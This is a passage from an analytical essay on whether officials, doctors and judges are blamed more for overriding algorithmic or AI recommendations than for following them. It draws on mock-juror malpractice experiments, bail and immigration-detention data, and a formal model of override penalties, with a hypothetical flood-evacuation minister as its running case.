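Researchers could test the two ideas directly by dividing participants among the four cases in the evacuation table. Each participant would read one case, in which the system recommends evacuating or staying and the minister follows or overrides it, and then rate how much blame the minister deserves. Every case would need the same number of deaths, the same odds beforehand and an equally good reason for the minister's decision. Otherwise participants might just be responding to their knowledge that floods usually kill more people than evacuations do.

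The researchers could also ask participants which choice they considered normal. They could tell half of them that the recommendation needed a signature and the other half that it took effect unless the minister vetoed it. Judging by how much ratings varied in the probation study, they would need roughly 1,500 participants for a good chance of detecting a five-point effect of acting or overriding.

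The most informative versions would be those where the system recommends evacuating and the minister's signature is needed. If participants blamed the minister more for leaving residents at home, overriding the system would matter more to them than acting. If they blamed the minister more for evacuating, omission bias would be the stronger effect, and a minister who feared blame would have a reason to ignore the system's warning. If they blamed the minister equally for either choice, the versions with advice to stay would show whether the two effects had cancelled out or neither existed.

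## How mock jurors judge doctors who overrode an AI

The most direct tests of an override penalty come from medicine, where researchers ask members of the public to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. For example, they can describe a radiologist who examines a brain scan, reports no bleeding and turns out to be wrong, and vary only whether an AI system found the bleed or missed it too. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm stay the same, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the AI. Real cases would be a poor substitute because, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, most malpractice claims settle out of court and the others can take years.

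These cases also keep omission bias out of the result. The radiologist reports no abnormality whether or not the AI agrees, so a dislike of harmful acts would affect both versions equally. One drawback is that flagging a scan as abnormal is a prediction, not a recommendation about what to do. The chemotherapy experiment described below used an explicit recommendation.

### Missed bleeds and missed cancers

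In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in the journal *NEJM AI*. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who missed lung cancer in a patient who later died. Each person read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the shares who did so:

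| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Before any mention of error rates, the override penalty was 23 percentage points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer. Each version had only about 130 readers, so these figures are imprecise. By a rough calculation, the true penalty is between 11 and 34 points for the bleed and 5 and 26 for the cancer.

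The jurors' responses supported one of the two parts of Surden's argument about judges. Jurors blamed the radiologist who missed the bleed clearly more for disagreeing with the AI than when there was no AI. Agreeing with the AI made no detectable difference, since the gap between 50% and 56% could easily be due to chance. So the penalty came mostly from extra blame for overriding, and following a mistaken AI did little to excuse the radiologist.

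In the bleed case, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% when they learned that half the AI's flags were false alarms. In the cancer case it fell only from 79% to 73%, which may be chance. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think "AI is magic" and sympathise more with radiologists once they know it makes mistakes.

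Jurors might also have been weighing the evidence sensibly. A flag that is wrong half the time is a weak warning, so ignoring it looks less careless. An all-clear that is wrong only 1% of the time is good evidence that a scan is normal, so a radiologist who reached the same conclusion looks more competent. This would explain why a high error rate and a low one both helped the defence. It also fits the idea that an override draws blame because it looks like ignoring a warning.

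Even jurors who learned an error rate judged radiologists who overrode the AI more harshly than those who agreed with it, by 15 points for the bleed and 17 for the cancer. This comparison is imperfect because the two groups of jurors learned different error rates. Still, if a ministry published its flood system's error rates, that might reduce blame for officials who follow the system about as much as for those who override it.

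### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In 2026, the same team published another study using the brain bleed case, in *Nature Health*. In the scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the scan, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient gets a drug that makes the bleeding worse and suffers permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, with the AI's flag in view. In the other, the radiologist reads it before and after seeing the flag, and finds no bleeding both times.

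In the study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 mock jurors (75%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-reading figure is close to what the team had found without AI.

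It is unclear why this helped. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, and that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. The second suggestion is odd, because the radiologist who read the scan once had rejected the AI's answer. Jurors might have given credit for extra effort, or they might have seen a disagreement as more honest when the radiologist had formed an opinion before knowing what the AI had found. The experiment changed both the number and the timing of the readings, so it can't separate these explanations. A version with two readings after the AI's flag would separate them.

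The experiment also had no version in which the AI missed the bleed, so a second reading might protect radiologists who wrongly agree with the AI just as much as those who wrongly override it. The override penalty would then be as large as before.

The minister by the river could copy this procedure by writing down an estimate of the flood risk before opening the system's advice. This may make the minister more reluctant to accept good advice, as committing to an answer first probably did for Almog's workers. But deferring to the AI has drawbacks too. Baird argues that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients bear the worry and expense of needless follow-up tests as a result.

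### When the AI recommends a treatment

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how people judge a doctor's response to an explicit AI recommendation. They recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or five times that dose. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A low rating implies a higher risk of liability.

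When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted it got an average rating of 5.77 and doctors who rejected it got 3.87. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the averages were much closer, at 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting. Tobia and colleagues concluded that following the AI and giving standard care both reduce liability. Rejecting a nonstandard dose recommended by the AI therefore does not lower a doctor's liability.

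In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany. American juries decide whether a doctor was negligent after hearing experts hired by each side, but German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the matter. The new experiment therefore included 248 German doctors, along with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults.

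| AI's advice and the doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

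Comparing doctors who accepted and rejected the same advice mixes two effects, because a doctor who rejects the standard dose both overrides the AI and departs from normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the override penalty more clearly. In the 2020 data, doctors who overrode the AI scored 1.22 points lower than those who followed it, for both the standard dose (4.55 versus 5.77) and the nonstandard dose (3.87 versus 5.09). Doctors who gave the nonstandard dose scored 0.68 points lower than those who gave the standard dose, both among those who followed the AI and among those who overrode it.

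This explains why accepting or rejecting the AI's advice made so little difference when it recommended nonstandard care. Jurors still judged the doctor just as harshly for overriding the AI, but overriding also meant returning to the standard dose, which offset more than half of that effect.

Tacconelli and colleagues report that they replicated the original findings. Among US adults the pattern was the same, but the override penalty was only 0.42 points for either dose, about a third of what it had been in 2020. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI use became more common. The smaller penalty is evidence against that prediction, though not strong evidence, because the two samples may have differed in other ways.

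German adults penalised overrides by 0.30 points for the standard dose and by almost nothing for the nonstandard one. The German doctors rated every decision more generously than the public did, but they still penalised overrides, by 0.24 points for the standard dose, which could be due to chance, and by 0.76 for the nonstandard dose, which probably wasn't. The sample was small and came from four university hospitals, so I wouldn't read much into the difference between the two doses. Still, the doctors seem to have penalised overrides roughly as much as American laypeople did, which should worry a minister who expects to face an inquiry staffed by experts.

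### Why the results for judges differ

In the probation study by Ozer and colleagues, respondents blamed a judge no more for overriding an algorithm than for following it. The medical studies made a similar comparison and almost always found a penalty for overriding. Timing can't explain the difference, because the probation data date from 2021 and 2022, between the two chemotherapy experiments.

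The AI turning out to be right doesn't by itself explain the gap, because rejected advice looks right in hindsight whenever an override ends badly, including the algorithm's advice to imprison the drunk driver. But the bleed was already on the scan when the radiologist looked at it, whereas the fatal crash had not yet happened when the judge passed sentence, so respondents could think the algorithm had been lucky or merely cautious. This difference probably accounts for some of the gap. It can't easily account for the chemotherapy results, since nobody could see on a chart which dose would harm the patient.

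Existing norms about the decision itself are a weaker explanation for the penalty. In both US samples, the penalty for overriding the AI was the same whether the AI recommended a standard or a nonstandard dose. A norm about who should decide could matter more. Tobia and colleagues told participants that the system had all the necessary approvals and that the hospital used it routinely, so norm theory implies that rejecting its advice would look abnormal. The respondents who read about the judge often wrote that judges should decide for themselves.

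The medical studies asked about legal liability, while the probation study asked about blame, but an older experiment suggests that this difference doesn't explain why the medical studies found a penalty. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, used a filmed malpractice trial about suspected appendicitis. In some versions, the doctor consulted a decision aid, a simple scoring system for symptoms. Using the aid did not affect whether jurors found the doctor liable. But jurors who did find the doctor liable wanted a harsher punishment if the doctor had gone against the aid's recommendation. The penalty appeared in jurors' anger, which is closer to political blame than a verdict is.

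In an earlier conference paper on that experiment, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) reported that jurors were more likely to find against a doctor who ignored a score pointing to appendicitis. This finding is not in the journal abstract. The conference paper also reported that jurors punished doctors more harshly for defying the aid whether it favoured operating or not, so the added punishment was for the override rather than for operating.

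Legal rules might shrink the penalty for overriding an AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, 199 mock jurors divided fault for accidents involving generative AI, and 36% of them gave some of it to the AI system. When they then learned that the system could not legally be at fault and had to divide the fault again, they often moved its share to the person who had used it or to the victim. If the same happens in malpractice trials, a doctor who follows bad advice takes on the AI's share of the fault, which makes following the AI riskier relative to overriding it.

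Different baselines don't explain the gap either, because the override penalty doesn't depend on the version without advice. It also matters little that the radiologists were judged by a yes-or-no verdict and the judge on a ten-point scale. If jurors' harshness follows a bell curve, the penalty is about 0.6 standard deviations for missing the bleed and about 0.45 for missing the cancer. Ozer and colleagues found no difference larger than 0.28 between their versions.

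Both sets of results best fit the explanation that blame depends on how much people trust the AI for the task at hand. In the bleed case, jurors became more lenient when they learned that half the flags were false alarms. In the probation study, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge more for an override. If people think AI is good at reading scans and poor at predicting crime, they will punish the radiologist for overriding it and excuse the judge. Nobody has put both cases to the same participants, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the minister's penalty would depend on the public's opinion of flood models.

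### What negligence law asks of a doctor

A jury's disapproval doesn't mean that the doctor broke a legal duty. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law a doctor is not negligent merely for declining to defer to a more accurate machine. The legal test is whether the doctor acted reasonably, not whether they chose the option with the best average record. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. In 1997, *Bolitho* added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

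Berz's main reason is that a system's average performance doesn't show whether it is right in an individual case. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular one, and it may do worse on patients who were rare in its training data. Doctors also often can't tell why a system reached its answer, so they can't judge whether the answer suits their patient. But Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, whom Berz cites, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require machines in some fields once they were demonstrably better at diagnosis.

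Berz accepts that doctors could have a duty to follow AI advice if the tool had regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidance in England. The tool's output would also have to make clinical sense to the doctor. Even then, departing from the advice would not be negligent by itself, but the doctor would have to give a reasoned explanation based on the patient or on known limits of the tool, not just unease. Blindly following the AI despite contrary clinical signs could also be negligent.

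This is a good argument about what courts should do, but it gives doctors limited reassurance where juries decide. Participants in the *Nature Health* study had read an orthodox legal standard, that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists, and three-quarters still found against the radiologist who read the scan once. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, expect liability to influence whether doctors follow AI advice. If so, a doctor's guess about how a jury would rule could affect that decision more than the legal doctrine does.

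Berz's standard would suit the minister by the river fairly well. The engineer's call about the unfinished levee gave the minister a specific fact that the system lacked, and a note of the call would serve as the reasoned explanation. Berz also warns that courts may draw inferences against a party that failed to keep records it should have kept. A minister who acted on the call but wrote nothing down might struggle to convince an inquiry that the call was the reason for the override.

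### What a study of ministers would need

A comparable study would keep the flood, the minister's decision and the deaths the same, and change only what the AI had advised. It would also include a version without AI, worded like the others, to show whether any penalty for overriding the AI came from extra blame for doing so or reduced blame for following it.

Participants would also need to know how reliable the system is, and the radiology results suggest giving them all the same full set of error rates while varying the system's accuracy between versions. Some participants could read that the system had detected a weak stretch of levee, and others that it had only estimated the odds of a failure. If the penalty appeared only when the system had detected the weak stretch, that would largely explain why radiologists fared worse than the judge.

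Researchers should vary whether the minister has a reason for disagreeing with the advice. In the radiology cases, the doctor simply saw no bleeding, which is a much weaker defence than an engineer's phone call. Researchers could also vary whether the minister recorded an estimate before seeing the advice.

They would then have to ask separately whether the minister was negligent, how much blame the minister deserves and whether the minister should resign, because the appendicitis trial suggests the answers could differ. The sample should include people who might judge a minister, such as former senior officials and political journalists, as the German experiment included doctors.

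A study would also need enough participants to detect the penalty. For yes-or-no verdicts near 50%, about 170 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of 15 percentage points, as in the cancer case. Detecting a five-point penalty with the same probability would take nearly 1,600 people per version.

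## Whether officials act as if overriding were costly

Studies with mock jurors can show how people react to an override, but not whether officials anticipate that reaction. Officials who expect extra blame for overriding should choose the recommended action more often than they would with the same facts and no recommendation. This effect is hard to isolate because most tools supply a prediction and a recommendation together, and a sensible official would respond to the prediction even if nobody assigned blame.

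Kentucky's bail judges already had access to a risk rating for each defendant when the state added recommendations for some defendants in June 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) uses this change to estimate the effect of a recommendation on its own.

### A recommendation added to a known score

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee known as a pretrial officer scored the defendant on a checklist of twelve questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge, who heard the risk level but not the score and set bail within a few minutes. The judge could require money bail, which the defendant had to post to leave jail, or grant what Albright calls lenient bail, which required no money.

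Starting on 8 June 2011, a new law recommended lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of all cases, so the legislature wanted far more leniency. To match judges' existing practice, it would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4.

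Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 in two ways. The first, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Before the law, judges granted lenient bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Afterward, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk cases, an increase of about 50%. The rate for high-risk cases showed no similar jump, which suggests that judges had not simply become more lenient in general because of crowded jails or a change of mood.

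The other method compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Someone who scored 13 was about as risky as someone who scored 14, but only the first got a recommendation. After the law took effect, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. Some of that gap arose because judges saw different labels, "moderate" and "high", and because defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both were also true before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so that is an increase of about 40%.

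The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. So the 6.2 points might include the reaction of judges who had never asked for the risk level before. To estimate how often judges had already been hearing it, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation didn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who heard the label always reacted to it in the same way, they heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

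Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation near the upper cut-off, and *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Because a fifth of the label's effect was new, the 6.2 points equal *R* + 0.2*L*. The old gap of 6.5 points included 80% of *L*, so *L* is at most 8.1 points, assuming a felony conviction never made judges more lenient. *R* is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%.

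These bounds leave out sampling error, which is probably substantial because less than three months of the data come from before the law. They also apply only to defendants near the cut-off, so they aren't a corrected version of the 50% figure, which covers everyone with a low or moderate score.

Albright's last check, which avoids most of this arithmetic, covers people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero on the checklist, about 7% of all cases. A judge learns nothing new from hearing that such a person is low risk. Yet the share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%, so the recommendation itself seems to have changed decisions.

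### What changed the judges' minds

Albright infers that the recommendation gave judges less to lose from mistakes. If a judge grants lenient bail and the defendant then commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature recommended leniency. In McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), an article for the Minneapolis Fed, Albright suggests that some of the blame may then shift from the judge to the legislature.

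The results fit this explanation, but they are mainly evidence against one rival, that recommendations work only by informing judges about risk. Judges may also have been obeying the law, which was firmer than the word "recommendation" suggests. According to the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant without money bail and "shall release" a moderate-risk defendant on the same terms. But judges still required money bail in more than half of low-risk and moderate-risk cases, so most of them don't seem to have felt bound by this. The statute refers to the risk a defendant poses, not to the score, which may have left room for judges who disagreed with the score.

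It is also hard to tell whether officials are obeying the law or avoiding blame, because a legal requirement gives them a strong excuse. Albright cites a report that New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A minister who followed advice from a ministry's own software would have a weaker excuse, so the Kentucky results may overstate how much an ordinary AI recommendation would change officials' decisions.

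The law may also have changed what judges considered normal. The label "moderate risk" doesn't specify how likely a defendant is to miss court, or what likelihood is too high for release. By recommending release for everyone below 14 points, the legislature answered the second question. A judge could accept that answer as guidance from elected representatives and become more lenient without thinking about headlines.

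Paperwork probably explains little of the increase. Judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but Albright reports that a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. However, another section of the same act (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2011) required judges to release certain drug defendants without money bail or explain their refusal in a written order, which could account for part of the increase.

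The effect of the reform also faded, which the blame explanation doesn't easily account for. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial, including those who paid to get out, rose from 63% to 67% after the reform, then fell below its old level within a couple of years. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how Kentucky judges used the scores or penalised judges for ignoring them. The judges' excuse was as good in 2015 as in 2011, so if it had been the main reason for their leniency, they should have kept using it. Perhaps they found that the excuse didn't work, or perhaps a new norm weakened as attention moved elsewhere.

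Even if Kentucky judges followed the recommendation because of blame, that doesn't show they feared a penalty for overriding it. Overriding it meant requiring money bail, and a decision that keeps someone in jail can hardly be publicly shown to be wrong. The judges would have to have followed the recommendation because it seemed to protect them from blame, but respondents in the probation study by Ozer and colleagues did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm.

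Some judges do rely on risk scores to justify their decisions, though. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large US counties. One admitted to sometimes citing the risk score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up, an unflattering account that a judge would have little reason to invent. In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges usually began by saying that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they ruled against it and said they were doing so "despite" the score.

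Esthappan concluded that judges take a political risk when they depart from a score to release someone who then misses court or gets arrested again, but suffer no political harm when they are harsher than the score suggests. Albright gives an example of that risk from Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail killed someone. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

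### Judges facing an election

An election gives judges more to lose from bad publicity but doesn't make the algorithm any better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied 55 bail judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017 in competitive partisan contests. Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward.

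Trust in the algorithm is a poor explanation for this, since judges had no obvious reason to trust it more before the election than after. But the judges may not have been deferring to it. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to impose harsher sentences as re-election approaches, because voters tend to favour harsher sentences. A judge who wanted to look tough would detain more high-risk defendants whatever the software recommended.

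Before an election, a judge who was deferring to the algorithm would release more of the defendants it recommended releasing, while one who was trying to look tough would release fewer. Over the whole study, judges released 88% of these defendants, so the rate could have moved either way. Angelova and colleagues highlight a shift in the high-risk group. If little changed for the others, neither general deference nor general toughness would explain the judges' behavior very well.

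The judges' behavior might fit better with a fear of being penalized for lenient overrides only. Releasing someone whom the algorithm recommended detaining is the decision an opponent could most easily use in a campaign advertisement. However, the defendants the algorithm recommends detaining are also the riskiest, so a judge who became nervous about risky people and never looked at the recommendation would have behaved in much the same way. Comparing defendants just above and just below the detention threshold, before and after the election, would help separate these explanations, though 17 judges may be too few for a clear answer.

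The extra caution seems to have achieved little, since the rate of pretrial misconduct (missing court or getting arrested again) hardly changed.

### Immigration officers and their supervisors

Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a risk tool to help decide whether to detain or release noncitizens. The tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the option to recommend release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases then fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

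The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, including many in which it would previously have recommended something else. Officers could still order a release, but Hausman found that they overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. When they did, supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers.

Albright warns against attributing this to the recommendations alone, because ICE changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time. Hausman likewise couldn't separate the effect of the new flight-risk scores from that of the new recommendations. ICE also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, which may have closed another route to release.

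The officers may have followed the tool because they were obeying their agency. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the tool's algorithm and argued that political preferences drove it. An officer who noticed that the tool had stopped recommending release could reasonably conclude that management wanted more people detained. That officer might follow the tool without trusting its predictions or fearing bad press.

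The ICE case shows one clear risk of overriding, that a supervisor may reverse the decision and remember who made it. The officers' behaviour before the change supports this. They overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people, but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. Hausman knows of no court where judges so rarely override advice to detain, and suggests that the officers' lack of independence might explain the difference. Home Office caseworkers are closer to ICE officers than to judges in how independent they are.

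### How often officials override

If officials were terrified of overriding recommendations, they would rarely do it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, even though releasing a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation carries the risk that should frighten them most.

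Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often overrode a tool's warnings that children were at high risk. The workers decide which hotline calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and since August 2016 the tool has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. During the period studied, it marked the highest-risk cases as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. If a child died after staff had dismissed such a warning, the county would face severe public criticism. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff investigated only 66% of these cases.

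A technical fault also helps show whether these overrides were sensible. The tool had miscalculated its inputs for some calls, so staff saw the wrong score. They investigated 57% of cases where the fault had wrongly triggered the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. They also caught some calls whose risk the tool had understated. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the understated ones and around 30% of the rest. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the understated ones, compared with 15% of the others.

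Needing a supervisor's approval to override may not have deterred staff much. Getting approval takes effort, but it also means the supervisor shares the blame if the decision goes wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that staff could trust a score and still not act on it, for instance because the county had recently investigated the same family.

The table compares override rates in these settings and in Virginia, where a tool identifies low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison or jail.

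| Officials | Overrode advice to be lenient | Overrode advice to be strict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges, mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% | Angelova and colleagues |
| Bail judges, Kentucky (median judge) | About two-thirds | No such advice | Stevenson and Doleac |
| Sentencing judges, Virginia | 57% | 27% | Hausman |
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never | Hausman |
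| Hotline staff, Allegheny County | No such advice | 34% | De-Arteaga and colleagues |

These rates are hard to reconcile with a strong, general fear of overriding. In Kentucky and Virginia and at ICE, officials mostly overrode advice to be stricter, as they would if they feared visible mistakes, but judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly did so to be more lenient. Officials who work under the same rules can also differ widely. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

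But a high override rate doesn't prove that nothing deters officials from overriding. A judge who disagrees with 70% of the advice and overrides 54% of it is following some advice they disagree with. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the advice changed from release to detain. The displayed risk score changed at the same threshold, so the drop combines the effects of the prediction and the recommendation, which Albright tried to separate.

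### Whether overriding made decisions worse

Officials' fear of overriding would matter less if most of their overrides were mistakes. Angelova and colleagues tested this in the mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. They matched the shares because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested again. A judge who overrode the algorithm only to release more or fewer people would match it on this test.

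The comparison requires a guess about how detained people would have behaved if released. Judges in this court got their cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the records of judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct (a missed court date or an arrest) among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. They also estimated that nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random.

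The 90% figure is a share of judges, not of overrides, and a judge who does worse than the algorithm on average may still be right in many individual cases. The test also depends on the law having given these judges a single measurable aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. It couldn't be used to evaluate a minister's override that reflected a different view about which deaths to risk.

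If most judges make decisions like bail worse by overriding the algorithm, a penalty for overriding could improve those decisions even if it were unfair, depending on which overrides it discouraged. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants, so a penalty that deterred all judges equally would remove good overrides along with bad ones.

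Fear of blame can also cause bad overrides. The less skilled judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. That event revealed almost nothing about the next defendant, and detaining more people did not detectably reduce misconduct. Albright notes that such a reaction could reflect a greater fear of being blamed for a release. If so, fear made these judges override the algorithm more, and increasing that fear might have made their decisions worse.

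The best 10% of judges contributed mostly information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put far more weight than the others on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and far less on demographic factors such as race. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Requiring every judge to defer to the algorithm would lose this information. A court might prefer to let only the best judges override, but it would struggle to identify them. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably who was good at overriding. A minister will never face that many comparable floods, so a minister's skill at overriding would be even harder to measure.

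An average also doesn't show how valuable overrides are when a system breaks. In Allegheny County, the people who compensated for the faulty scores could still look up the original records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. If a ministry discouraged overrides for ten years because most were mistakes, it might have nobody left who knew what to do when an engineer called about an unfinished levee.

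### Telling fear of blame from trust in the machine

Officials who follow a recommendation because they trust it will change their own estimate of the risk, but officials who follow it because they fear blame may not. Researchers could ask officials for a private estimate before and after they see the recommendation. Suppose the minister by the river thinks the levee has a 5% chance of failing, reads the system's estimate of 1%, and then decides not to evacuate. If the minister's own estimate has fallen to 1%, trust explains the decision. If it is still 5%, trust doesn't explain the decision, and fear of blame is a plausible reason for it. The researchers would have to keep the estimates confidential, because a minister who expected an inquiry to read them would have a reason to write down 1%.

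Another test would give all officials the recommendation but show it to only some of their managers. Trust in the AI should have the same effect in both groups, whereas officials who feared blame would follow the recommendation more often when their manager could see it. In Almog's experiments, people relied on AI less when others could see how much they used it, but they had only their image to worry about. Running the test with caseworkers, whose mistakes can harm people, would show whether fear of blame outweighs the wish to look independent.

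Some officials follow advice simply because they are busy. One judge told Esthappan that a risk score was most useful when there was no time to read the file. Unless researchers compare officials with similar workloads, they might mistake haste for trust in the advice or fear of overriding it.

A government could also test whether fear of discipline deters overrides. It could promise not to discipline officials who override a recommendation and record a reason, and introduce the promise in one office at a time. The promise would give officials no new information about the system's accuracy, so if they began to override it more often, fear of discipline had probably been deterring them. The government could then compare the outcomes of the additional overrides with those of the overrides officials were already making. If the additional ones turned out worse, the fear had been preventing some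 mistakes.

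## Whether expected blame outweighs expected credit

An official who overrides a recommendation risks extra blame if the override fails and may earn extra credit if it works. Whether the expected blame outweighs the expected credit depends on how likely each is as well as how large, because failure and success are rarely equally likely. An official who will probably earn the credit and escape the blame can expect to gain from overriding, even if the blame would be much larger than the credit.

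In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022, revised January 2024), McLaughlin and Spiess formally model the blame side of this comparison. They treat a recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it, and work out how that penalty changes decisions.

### How added blame changes a decision

In the model, an official chooses between a safe option and a risky one. For example, a judge can jail a defendant (safe) or release them (risky) without knowing whether they would commit a crime. The loss is c_I if the judge jails someone who would have done no harm (needless caution), c_II if the judge releases someone who then does harm, and zero if the decision is correct.

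Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance of harm after considering everything, including the recommendation. The expected cost of taking the risk is *p* × c_II, and the expected cost of playing safe is (1 − *p*) × c_I. Taking the risk is at least as good as playing safe when *p* is no higher than

c_I / (c_I + c_II).

If harm is four times as costly as needless caution, so that c_I = 1 and c_II = 4, this threshold is 20%.

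Now suppose the system recommended the safe option. A judge who takes the risk anyway and turns out to be wrong pays an extra cost, Δ_II, which is the override penalty. This cost falls on the judge and not on the public. The judge will now take the risk only when *p* is no higher than

c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II).

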